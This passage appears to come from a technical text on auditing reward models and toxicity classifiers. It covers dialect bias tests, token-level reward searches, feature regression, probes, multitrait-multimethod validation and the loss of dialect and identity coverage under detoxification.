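After tracing the labels, a developer will have some suspicions about the score, for example that it penalizes AAE or rewards length. Several kinds of test can measure these suspected faults, and some can find faults that nobody suspected. The tests need only the score and a fixed set of texts, so they take little compute compared with a training run, but they can't show what a policy will write after training on the score.

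### Matched pairs

The simplest test is to change one feature of a text that ought not to matter, then score both versions. If the score changes but the meaning doesn't, the change in score is construct-irrelevant variance. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used this test to check 17 reward models for bias against AAE. They started from RewardBench, a public benchmark in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. They removed the programming examples, which left 1,843 items, and used a set of rules to convert the prompts and replies from standard American English into AAE. Some rules change the grammar, so that "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?", and others change the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

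With everything in AAE, all 17 models picked the better reply less often. Accuracy dropped by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. For the question about the PIN, one model scored a refusal above the reply "1234" when everything was in standard English, but scored "1234" higher when everything was in AAE.

Mire and colleagues then compared scores for the same reply in the two dialects. All 17 models scored the standard English version higher on average, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations (Cohen's d). The comparison that most resembled training kept the prompt in AAE and varied only the dialect of the reply. All 17 models again scored the standard English reply higher, with d from 0.34 to 0.85. Training on any of these scores would therefore push a policy toward answering AAE speakers in standard English.

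Whether that push is an error depends on the construct. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A developer could reasonably decide, after asking AAE speakers, that the assistant should answer in standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because a missing verb in the question doesn't make giving out a PIN more helpful or harmless under any sensible definition of those terms.

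The translation is the experiment's weak point. AAE speakers checked the rules, but students who spoke AAE gave the output of the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. The reward models may have given the text lower scores because it was awkward. Mire and colleagues also tested the models on 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAE tweets with a standard English version of each. Six models scored standard English higher, nine scored AAE higher, and two showed no significant difference. But the tweets had no prompts, so the models scored them as replies to an empty prompt, and tweets are not much like a chatbot's answers. It would help to score a third version of each RewardBench text, written in equally awkward standard English. If the score fell as far for that version, awkwardness would be a more likely cause than dialect.

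### When the prompt varies and the reply does not

A later test found a much less consistent bias. *The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) used ten reward models of 3 to 70 billion parameters to score 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and AAE. Both versions of a problem came with the same correct answer, so only the dialect of the prompt varied. Eight of the ten models showed a statistically significant preference, but its direction changed with the task.

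| Type of problem | Average score in standard English minus score in AAE |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

These effects were small, with d at most 0.25 in either direction. If the gaps within pairs are roughly bell-shaped, the favoured version scored higher in at most about 60% of pairs. With 1,200 pairs, a standard test can detect a d of about 0.06, so "eight of ten" partly reflects the sample size. The averages also pool models that score on different scales, which gives more weight to models with a wide range.

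The two studies used different reward models and different texts, and either could explain part of the disagreement, but the difference in what varied within the pairs probably matters more. Training shifts probability among replies to the same prompt. If a prompt in AAE lowers the reward of every reply to it by 0.43, this multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, exp(−0.43/β), which cancels when the probabilities are normalized to sum to one, so the optimal policy doesn't change. The dialect of the prompt changes the optimum only if it moves some replies' rewards more than others', and the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found suggests that it does.

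A gap between two replies to the same prompt does not cancel. If it were also 0.43, then at β = 0.1 the optimum would multiply the odds of the favoured reply by exp(4.3), or about 74. So a small d is not reassuring in itself. The effect of training depends on the size of the gap relative to β, and on whether the gap is between replies to the same prompt.

Elle's results are a good reason not to say that reward models penalize AAE in general. The experiment with a fixed AAE prompt is the better guide for predicting the dialect of a trained policy's replies, despite the doubts about its translations. Neither study trained a policy, so any claim about what a policy would do is inferred from the scores.

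### Pairs in which the construct changes

A score that gave every text the same number would pass all of these tests, so an audit also needs pairs that differ in the construct and as little else as possible. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as judges on both kinds of pair. Some edits changed only a text's register, while others changed its claim, and for those human annotators decided which way the verdict should move. At settings where the judges were about equally steady, they scored 0.945 for stability under changes of register but only 0.319 for responsiveness to changes in the claim. They tended to respond when a claim was widened to cover more cases, but largely failed to respond when it was stated with more certainty.

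Using these judges' scores as reward would do little to discourage overclaiming, but a developer who saw only the 0.945 would think well of the judges.

Matched pairs give unusually clear evidence because, when two versions differ only by the edit, only the edit can explain a difference in score. But they test only the features the auditor thought to vary. An auditor who tests dialect and length will not learn that the score also depends on whether a reply mentions religion.

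### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, so it is possible to score every one-token reply to a prompt. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten highly ranked reward models, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and sorted the results. There were about 128,000 replies for models built on Llama 3, Meta's open language model, and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

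Two models from the same developer gave quite different lists. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs, profanities and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also placed words for minority groups near the bottom, and the Llama-based model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists".

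An auditor probably wouldn't think to build a matched pair to test that comparison in advance. Christian and colleagues suspect that identity groups appear disproportionately in the replies that raters reject, so the reward model learns to give lower scores to the words themselves. If so, this bias has the same cause as the one in Jigsaw's early classifier, which called "I am a gay man" toxic.

The search also showed that most of the models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. This is partly because pleasant words are common. But after Christian and colleagues controlled for sentiment, the link remained significant in five of the ten models for "greatest", and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever. How often people use a word has nothing to do with whether it names the worst thing ever, so this is construct-irrelevant variance too.

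On questions about the greatest or best thing, the models' scores also differed more among pleasant words than among unpleasant ones. Christian and colleagues suggest that rewards may be less sensitive to differences among bad replies because raters are usually told to pick the better reply, never the worse. This would matter for a harmlessness reward, which has to distinguish a slightly rude reply from a dangerous one.

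The search is complete only for one-token answers to the chosen question, and policies seldom answer in one token. A word's score in isolation may not carry over into a sentence. Using the same method, Elle found that tokens that appeared only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than tokens that appeared only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yet whole algorithm problems scored lower in AAE. An auditor who had looked only at the tokens would have predicted the wrong direction. (The two lists also differ in more than dialect, since "Calculate" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever.)

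For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. The best strings it found were often ungrammatical and full of emoji. A KL penalty would keep a policy from writing most such strings, because its starting model almost never writes them. They still show what the score rewards when the text doesn't have to be ordinary English.

### What the reward model inherits

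The split between "love" and "freedom" followed the base model, the language model from which the developer builds the reward model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad values. Agency covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friends". On 27 positive versions of the question, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than reward models built on Gemma did. On 27 negative versions, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. Before any preference training, the original Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

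To rule out other causes, they trained pairs of reward models on identical comparisons with identical settings, changing only the base model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Both models learned from the same raters, so the remaining gap cannot have come from the raters' preferences.

With roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma shrank to a small one, but those built on Qwen, Alibaba's open model, still differed from both after 100,000. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large gap, though their developers had used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

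In a similar case from Elle's study, one provider's 8-billion-parameter reward models had a dialect gap of +0.41 when built on a plain Llama model and −0.19 when built on the instruction-tuned version. The record of how a score was made should therefore name the base model as well as the raters and their instructions.

These experiments show that a developer who switches to another base model may change what the reward favours without touching the labels. The KL penalty offers little protection if the policy's starting model belongs to the same family as the reward model, because the penalty and the reward will then favour similar answers. Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, and the experiments do not show that either base model is worse.

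### Which features earn reward

Regression can estimate how much each of many features contributes to the score on realistic texts. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, applied it to 160,800 pairs of replies that Anthropic had published for training helpful and harmless models. They had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, mark each text for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence, positive tone and refusal. They then fitted

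r(t) = α + Σ β_f · t_f + error

where r(t) is the reward for text t, t_f is 1 if the text has feature f and 0 if it does not, and α is a separate constant for each pair, which absorbs the effect of the prompt. They call the coefficient β_f the feature imprint (it has no connection with the β that weights the KL penalty). It estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

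A small open reward model had two versions, one trained without the Anthropic data and one trained with it. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first version to 2.09 in the second, whose rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the Anthropic comparisons thus moved the score toward its intended construct, but eloquence still added about 0.8 points to a reply's score.

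A coefficient like 2.09 depends on which features the regression includes. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for refusing and nothing for harmlessness. If 70% of harmless replies in the data are refusals and 10% of harmful ones are, a regression on harmlessness alone will give harmlessness an imprint of 2 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 1.2. Adding refusal to the regression reduces that imprint to zero. An auditor who left refusal out would record a healthy response to harmlessness, but a policy trained on this reward would learn to refuse harmless questions. Revel and colleagues included refusal, so their estimate avoids this particular mistake, but a feature that nobody listed could cause the same problem.

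The labels for the features also came from a language model, and other language models gave unstable answers for some of them. If the labeller and the reward model both mistake confident prose for helpfulness, the regression will make the reward model appear to track helpfulness.

### When the score disagrees with the raters

Revel and colleagues also measured what they call alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. It fell from 43% before training on the Anthropic data to 26% afterwards. The table shows what happened to the pairs during training. Its last column gives the share in which GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice, among pairs where it found a difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

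| Human choice scored higher before training? | After training? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 48% | 86% |
| No | Yes | 26% | 74% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 47% |
| No | No | 18% | 34% |

The last column makes it doubtful that the 26% is an error rate. On the pairs that the reward model got "wrong" both before and after training, a separate model also disagreed with the human choice about two times in three. The human raters may have been careless there, or the two models may make the same error in how they assess helpfulness. Revel and colleagues lean toward noise in the labels, because GPT-4 Turbo could not separate the two replies in 73% of all pairs and the researchers themselves found the replies in many pairs hard to tell apart. It would be more convincing to have new raters judge a small sample of the disputed pairs without seeing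 either the old label or the score.

Some of the errors came from style. Revel and colleagues had another model reword 1% of the pairs in a different tone and kept those whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness stayed the same. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made the preferred reply sound less positive, the odds that the model would switch to the other reply rose by 13%.

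### Information that the reward may not use

Regression examines only a reward model's scores. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also test what information is available in them. The model turns a prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, h·w. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that leaves h unchanged and trains a simple classifier, or probe, to predict labels from it for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The labels come from existing datasets.

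On the easier version, with two possible labels for each property, the best reward model averaged 79.6%, while an ordinary Llama model of the same size, without reward training, averaged 75.2%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that reward models capture human preferences, but the evidence is fairly weak because the ordinary model already had most of the information. The figures for single properties also need careful interpretation. Five reward models of quite different origins all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes mostly predicted the more common label. One 13-billion-parameter reward model reached only 54.5% on harmlessness, little better than guessing, while an ordinary chat model of the same size reached 78.1%.

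A successful probe shows that the information is present in h, but the reward may not depend on it. Suppose h has two numbers, one for fluency and one for accuracy, and the reward is 1 × fluency + 0 × accuracy. A probe will read accuracy perfectly, but accuracy has no effect on the reward. A failed probe is more informative because the reward is itself a weighted sum of h. If the probe had enough data and training to find a weighted sum that separates harmful from harmless replies, and still failed, the reward cannot separate them either. A developer can therefore rely on MRMBench more for ruling out reward models than for approving them.

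Wang and colleagues also used h to group labelled replies into clusters and measure how far a new reply lay from the nearest one. A large distance suggests that the reply is unlike anything in the labelled data, so its reward is less trustworthy. When they left such replies out of reinforcement learning, the trained policy beat its starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% for ordinary training and 54% when they left out the same number of replies at random. They ran each kind of training only once and used GPT-4 as the judge, but the method takes little compute and addresses an important risk, that a policy will drift toward texts the audit never covered.

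They also report that probe accuracy correlates strongly with the quality of the trained policies. In contrast, *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes the correlation between reward model benchmarks and later performance as poor.

### Three labels or one impression

A developer may want separate scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each score can agree well with its own human ratings even if all three measure the same thing, such as a general impression that the reply is good, so checking each score against those ratings will not reveal the overlap.

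In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell (of Campbell's law) and Donald Fiske proposed a way to test what a score responds to. The tester measures several constructs, each by several methods, and tabulates the correlations between all the measures. Two measures may correlate because they share a construct or because they share a method, and the matrix lets the tester compare the two influences.

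In the invented matrix below, a reward model and a group of people each score the same replies on the three constructs. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and the bold figures are correlations between the two methods' scores for the same construct.

| | Model: helpful | Model: honest | Model: harmless | People: helpful | People: honest | People: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: helpful | (0.87) | | | | | |
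| Model: honest | 0.87 | (0.90) | | | | |
| Model: harmless | 0.81 | 0.82 | (0.83) | | | |
| People: helpful | **0.77** | 0.74 | 0.68 | (0.82) | | |
| People: honest | 0.68 | **0.72** | 0.64 | 0.69 | (0.74) | |
| People: harmless | 0.63 | 0.64 | **0.71** | 0.65 | 0.62 | (0.78) |

The bold figures (0.77, 0.72 and 0.71) are the convergent evidence, and they look good. A developer who compared the model with people one construct at a time would probably approve all three scores.

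The discriminant evidence comes from the other figures. Campbell and Fiske required each bold figure to exceed the others in its row and column among the correlations between methods. Honesty fails, because the model's honesty score correlates 0.74 with people's ratings of helpfulness and only 0.72 with their ratings of honesty. Helpfulness and harmlessness pass, but by margins as small as 0.03. (Perspective API's scores failed in a similar way when its identity attack score tracked the hate speech scale less closely than its general toxicity score did.)

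They also required each bold figure to exceed the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method. All three constructs fail this test badly, since the model's scores for them correlate with each other at 0.81 to 0.87. Random error in the scores lowers these correlations. Dividing a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this. For the model's helpfulness and honesty scores, the result is 0.87/√(0.87 × 0.90), or about 0.98, so apart from random error the two scores are practically the same.

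The next table sets the averages from this matrix beside those from another invented case, in which the constructs really are distinct.

| Average correlation between | Three distinct constructs | One general impression |
|---|---|---|
| The same construct, model and people | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Different constructs, model and people | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Different constructs, both scored by the model | 0.20 | 0.83 |
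| Different constructs, both scored by people | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The first row is identical in both cases, so the usual check does not distinguish them. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) applied this kind of matrix to personality tests taken by language models and required a construct's convergent correlation to exceed the discriminant ones by more than 0.40 on average. Based only on correlations between the model and people, the margin is 0.57 when the constructs are distinct and 0.06 when they are not. The 0.40 is a convention, but a margin of 0.06 would fail any reasonable threshold.

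The figures for the general impression come from a simple model in which each score combines that impression with the construct, effects specific to the scoring method, and noise. The impression accounts for 85% of the variance in the reward model's honesty score, and honesty accounts for 1%. A developer who added the three scores to balance the constructs would mostly be counting one impression three times. Giving the honesty score more weight would barely help, because that score mostly reflects the same impression.

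### Choosing methods and replies for the matrix

The matrix is informative only if the methods have different weaknesses. A reward model trained on one group's ratings will reproduce that group's confusions, so the agreement between them partly reflects shared errors. A second language model may be no better as a comparison. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used human ratings as its main standard because language models that judge other language models may share their biases.

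Christian and colleagues (2025) found some reason for this caution when they used reward models to rank thousands of people, things and concepts. The models' rankings correlated 0.55 with each other on average, but only 0.29 with a ranking built from 1.8 million human comparisons on a public website. The site's visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, another reward model would have been a poor check on any of these models. A better second method would be to check a reply's claims against sources when measuring honesty, and to test whether people can complete a task with the reply's help when measuring helpfulness.

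High correlations between constructs can also result from the choice of replies. If the sample mixes replies from a strong model and a weak one, the strong model's may well be more helpful, more honest and less harmful at once. Scores for the three constructs would then correlate strongly even if each score were valid. The remedy is to include replies that are good in one respect and bad in another, such as a fluent false answer, a blunt true one, a refusal to help with a harmless request, and accurate instructions for something dangerous. These may be rare in ordinary output, and a random sample of a few hundred replies could easily contain none. If the honesty score ranks the fluent false answer above the blunt true one, a policy trained on that score can gain reward by replacing blunt true answers with fluent false ones.

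## Toxicity scores and the loss of dialect and identity terms

In 2021, two groups of researchers measured what a language model loses when a developer uses a biased toxicity score to make it less toxic. Both found that detoxified models wrote less toxic text but became worse at modelling text by and about minority groups. Their models were small by present standards, and neither group used reinforcement learning, although some of their methods were similar to it. These studies are still the most direct evidence available.

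### Four methods on GPT-2

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. All four methods used the same collection of online comments with toxicity labels from Jigsaw.

- Fine-tuning continued the model's training on non-toxic comments, so that it would forget how to write toxic ones.
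- Plug and play language models (PPLM) used a toxicity classifier that takes the model's internal state as its input. During generation, PPLM repeatedly adjusted that state in the direction that lowered the classifier's score.
- GeDi combined the model's probability for each next token with probabilities from a smaller language model trained on the labelled comments.
- Filtering sampled ten continuations and kept the one with the lowest toxicity score.

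Filtering is best-of-n, with n = 10 and the negated toxicity score as the reward. GeDi resembles reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the estimated probability that the text is non-toxic, raised to a power ω. If the reward r is the logarithm of the estimated probability that a whole reply is non-toxic, the optimal policy's factor exp(r/β) is that probability raised to the power 1/β. Raising ω therefore has roughly the same effect as lowering β, although GeDi works one token at a time and doesn't change the model's weights.

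### What GPT-2 lost

Xu and colleagues measured the loss with perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model does as well as guessing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. They computed it on non-toxic tweets in white-aligned English, AAE versions of the same tweets, and 1,000 other tweets that mentioned groups such as gay people or Muslims.

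Under PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on the tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned a group. Perplexity is a per-token average, so these factors compound over the length of a tweet. With average rises, a 20-token tweet becomes about 3 million times less probable if it is in white-aligned English and about 5 trillion times less probable if it mentions a group.

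GeDi showed how the damage depends on the strength of the method. Before any detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was about 3 times its perplexity on white-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised ω, the ratio grew to almost 400. The tweets came in pairs with the same content, so a difference in topic can't explain this. (GeDi's default setting made perplexities nearly infinite, and for their main comparison they used an ω a hundred times smaller.)

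They also used the first half of each of 50 tweets per dialect as a prompt, generated 30 more tokens, and had three crowdworkers compare each continuation with one from the unmodified GPT-2. All four methods produced less toxic text. But more than 80% of the annotators found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and every method except fine-tuning made the text less fluent.

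Quality was lower again when the prompt was in AAE. Annotators preferred GeDi's continuation for relevance only half as often on AAE prompts as on prompts in white-aligned English. The figure for any single method is rough because the 50 prompts per dialect were spread over four methods, but the direction was the same for relevance, fluency and style. Perplexity could not capture the effect of filtering, which discards finished texts without changing the model's probabilities. The annotators could judge that effect because they saw the filtered output.

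### A larger model with filtered training data

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind tried to reduce the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored every document with Perspective API, dropped those above a threshold, and trained a new model on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also filtered outputs by sampling up to four continuations and stopping at the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If none scored that low, they kept the lowest-scoring one. They used PPLM as well, and combined the methods.

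In the usual automatic test, based on RealToxicityPrompts, a model continues each prompt 25 times. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5 on Perspective API.

| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
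| Outputs filtered | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

By this measure, the combined methods had nearly solved the problem. To see how much filtering the training data had worsened the model, Welbl and colleagues measured loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Filtering at 0.05 raised the loss by 0.9 on the web pages most likely to be toxic and by 0.17 on those least likely to be, which is roughly the desired pattern.

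Filtering raised the model's loss on some kinds of harmless text more than others. The unmodified model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering the loss rose more for the women. Among sentences about ethnic groups, the loss rose most on those about Hispanic Americans. The unmodified model had a lower loss on these sentences than on those about European Americans (3.46 against 3.68), so the increases were not simply largest where the model was already weak. The loss also rose more on AAE tweets than on tweets in white-aligned English. AAE makes up only about 0.07% of C4, and the unmodified model already performed poorly on it.

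Despite this, raters found the detoxified models' text about as comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt as the unmodified model's, with differences of at most four percentage points. A developer who checked only toxicity and fluency would have concluded that detoxification had almost no drawbacks. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarize a newer detoxification method by these same two measures, saying that it reduces toxicity more while preserving fluency.

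### What a high score means after detoxification

Welbl and colleagues had people rate 300 continuations from each model, oversampling those with high toxicity scores. Among continuations that Perspective API scored above 0.75, raters judged far fewer to be toxic after strong detoxification than before it. Most of the high-scoring continuations after strong detoxification were false positives. One passage about learning the double bass and the bassoon scored 0.95, and another about salmon production scored 0.90.

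Identity terms were a common cause. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the unmodified model's flagged outputs (those scoring above 0.5) and in 30.2% after training on the most strictly filtered data. The share would have risen from 4.1% to about 30% if the number of flagged outputs with the word had stayed the same while nine in ten of the others disappeared, so the filtered model need not have written about gay people any more often. One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged outputs with the word and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

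The base-rate effect described earlier explains part of the pattern. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 5% of harmless ones. The table shows what it flags in 10,000 texts as toxicity becomes rarer. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic.

| Share of texts that are toxic | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
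| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |

The classifier is the same in every row. A better one would have the same problem when toxic texts are rarer. If it flagged 1% of harmless texts, its precision would still fall to 48% when 1% of texts are toxic, and to 8% when 0.1% are.

In the table, when 1% of the texts are toxic, the classifier flags 585 in 10,000, of which only 90 are toxic. A developer who uses the classifier as a reward and wants to halve the number of flagged texts has to eliminate about 293 of them. Even if training removed all 90 toxic texts, at least 203 harmless ones would have to go too. These would be whatever kinds of harmless text the classifier flags, such as texts that mention gay people or sound like AAE.

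The table holds both error rates fixed, but training changes them. Detoxification removes the toxic texts that the classifier catches, so those it misses make up more of what is left, and the share it catches will fall from 90%. If that share fell to 50% when 1% of texts were toxic, precision would be 9% rather than 15%. Training also makes harmless texts with high scores rarer, so the share of harmless texts flagged may fall below 5%, which would raise precision. On a chart, the classifier would seem to be getting more accurate, even though precision rose because the policy had stopped writing the harmless texts that the classifier gets wrong, which is the loss of coverage.

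Automatic scores can also misjudge how well detoxification works for different speakers. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts and found that, even after the strictest filtering of the training data, automatic scoring flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of tweets in African American English (AAE) and 14% of those in white-aligned English. Human raters saw similar levels of toxicity in the two sets, with average scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for white-aligned English.

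The automatic and human figures are not directly comparable, because the automatic ones are the share of prompts with at least one flagged continuation among many, while the human ones are averages over single continuations. If every continuation had the same independent chance of a flag, and there were 25 per prompt, 0.22 and 0.14 would correspond to about 1.0% and 0.6% of continuations. (The real averages are probably higher, since some prompts are more likely than others to produce flagged continuations.) With 100 continuations per dialect and standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, the human evaluation was too small to detect a difference of that size. The ratings don't support the gap in the automatic scores, but they don't rule it out.

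### Why a small rise in loss can hide a large bias

A developer can look for lost coverage by measuring loss on texts about each group, as Welbl and colleagues did. They warn that although a large rise in loss is a sign of bias, a small rise doesn't show that bias is absent.

Their argument considers a filter that samples a text x from the model and accepts it with probability c(x), trying again after each rejection. However much the filter dislikes a text, it accepts it with a probability of at least ε. If p(x) is the model's probability for the text, the probability after filtering is

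p_filtered(x) = p(x)·c(x)/Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, filtering can reduce the probability of any text by at most a factor of ε. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n shows that the loss per token rises by at most

−(1/n)·ln ε

The bound holds for any classifier, however biased. The filter applies one penalty to each text, and the loss divides that penalty across all the tokens.

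Suppose that 20% of a model's texts mention women, that each text has 100 tokens, and that a badly biased filter accepts only one in ten thousand of the texts that mention women but accepts all others. The bound is 9.21/100, or about 0.092. The actual rise in loss for these texts is about 0.090, because Z is 0.8. If the loss started at 3.41, as it did for the sentences about actors, it would increase by less than 3%. Yet the share of outputs that mention women would fall from one in five to one in forty thousand.

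Welbl and colleagues computed the rise in loss from choosing the best of four samples and got between 0.09 and 0.13 for every group, which looks small and fair. Counting the outputs that mention a group can distinguish a harmless filter from the one in the example, which figures like these can't do. About 200 in a thousand outputs would mention women before the filter, and probably none would after it.

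They add that training doesn't avoid the problem, because a new model that learned to imitate the filtered outputs perfectly would have the same bias and the same reassuringly low loss. The same holds for a policy trained with a reward, which may avoid an entire subject and incur a penalty that is tiny when averaged over tokens.

### How far the 2021 results carry

Detoxification lowered human ratings of toxicity in both studies, and in the DeepMind study these ratings fell roughly in step with the automatic scores. The average rating for continuations of AAE prompts dropped from 0.11 to 0.02, so people who write in AAE also got a less abusive model. Any loss of coverage has to be weighed against that benefit.

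Some of the damage in the GPT-2 study probably had nothing to do with toxicity labels. The methods were trained on comments but tested on tweets, and Xu and colleagues attribute part of the rise in perplexity and part of the fall in quality to this change of domain. The change affects both dialects, but it could hurt AAE more if the comments contained less of it, because fine-tuning on mostly standard English text would pull a model away from AAE. The study lacks a control that would have separated the two causes, such as a model fine-tuned on a random sample of the comments, toxic ones included.

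The DeepMind study is less exposed to this objection because its filtered and unfiltered models learned from the same web pages, apart from those the filter removed. Its weakness is that it used low thresholds. They ran from 0.05 to 0.2, while moderators, as Welbl and colleagues point out, are usually advised to act on Perspective scores of 0.7 to 0.9. The filters therefore removed many pages with ambiguous scores, and Jigsaw had focused its work against bias on higher scores. A higher threshold would probably have preserved more coverage but left more toxicity.

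Both groups blamed the biases in toxicity data described earlier rather than detoxification itself. Welbl and colleagues wrote that the trade-off is "not necessarily unavoidable" if future classifiers are less biased. That is plausible, but neither group tested it by repeating the experiment with a less biased classifier.

Whether some losses count as failures also depends on what the developer wants from the model. Welbl and colleagues did not think it safe for a language model to use reclaimed slurs, because the model doesn't belong to the groups that use them among themselves. A developer who agrees will count losing these words as a success. It is harder to count it as a success when a model can't continue an ordinary tweet in AAE, or when a chatbot will discuss Christianity but not Islam, as Xu and colleagues note of Microsoft's Zo.

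The largest doubt concerns the methods, since neither group trained a policy on a toxicity reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so what the model learns on one set of prompts can spread to others, and it usually includes a KL penalty, which fine-tuning and filtering lack. Today's assistants also start from much larger models, with more AAE in their training data in absolute terms. The 2021 evidence applies directly to best-of-n. It also makes a similar loss likely under reinforcement learning when the score has a similar bias and the KL penalty is light, but it can't be used to predict how large that loss would be.

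### Detectors as rewards in 2026

Researchers still train policies on toxicity detectors, often to test something else. In *Dr. Post-Training*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide which training examples should shape each update, and test it partly on detoxification. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a public hate speech detector supplied the reward. Their two main variants ended with toxicity an order of magnitude lower than with ordinary PPO. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on the same model to test a method for discarding harmful training samples. Their method reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training.

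Both experiments count faster optimization of the detector's score as progress. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but whether it shows that the policy improved depends on the detector. Annotators wrote many of this detector's training examples to fool earlier versions of it, so it may rely less on identity terms than the classifiers of 2021 did. It also measures hate speech, a narrower construct than toxicity, so a policy could score well and still be rude.

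Toxicity is rare in these experiments even before training, so true positives are scarce from the start and become scarcer as training succeeds. Hu and colleagues follow a recipe from Hugging Face's *trl documentation*, which uses the smallest GPT-Neo for a demonstration because it was the most toxic of four small models on a sample of the same prompts. That model's average toxicity score was about 0.02, and the lowest of the four was below 0.01. An average of 0.02 means that at most 4% of texts can score above 0.5, so this detector must flag fewer harmless texts than the invented one in the table.

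The form of the reward also matters. Liu and colleagues rewarded the policy with the detector's logit for "not hate", the raw output before it is converted to a probability. Logits behave much like log-odds, so the reward rises by about 2.3 points when the estimated probability of hate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and by the same amount when it falls from 50% to 9%. A reader would notice only the second change. If a harmless mention of Muslims raised the estimate from 0.1% to 1%, the sentence would still be far below any usual threshold for flagging, but the policy would lose about 2.3 points for writing it. If the reward were the probability of "not hate", the policy would lose only 0.009.

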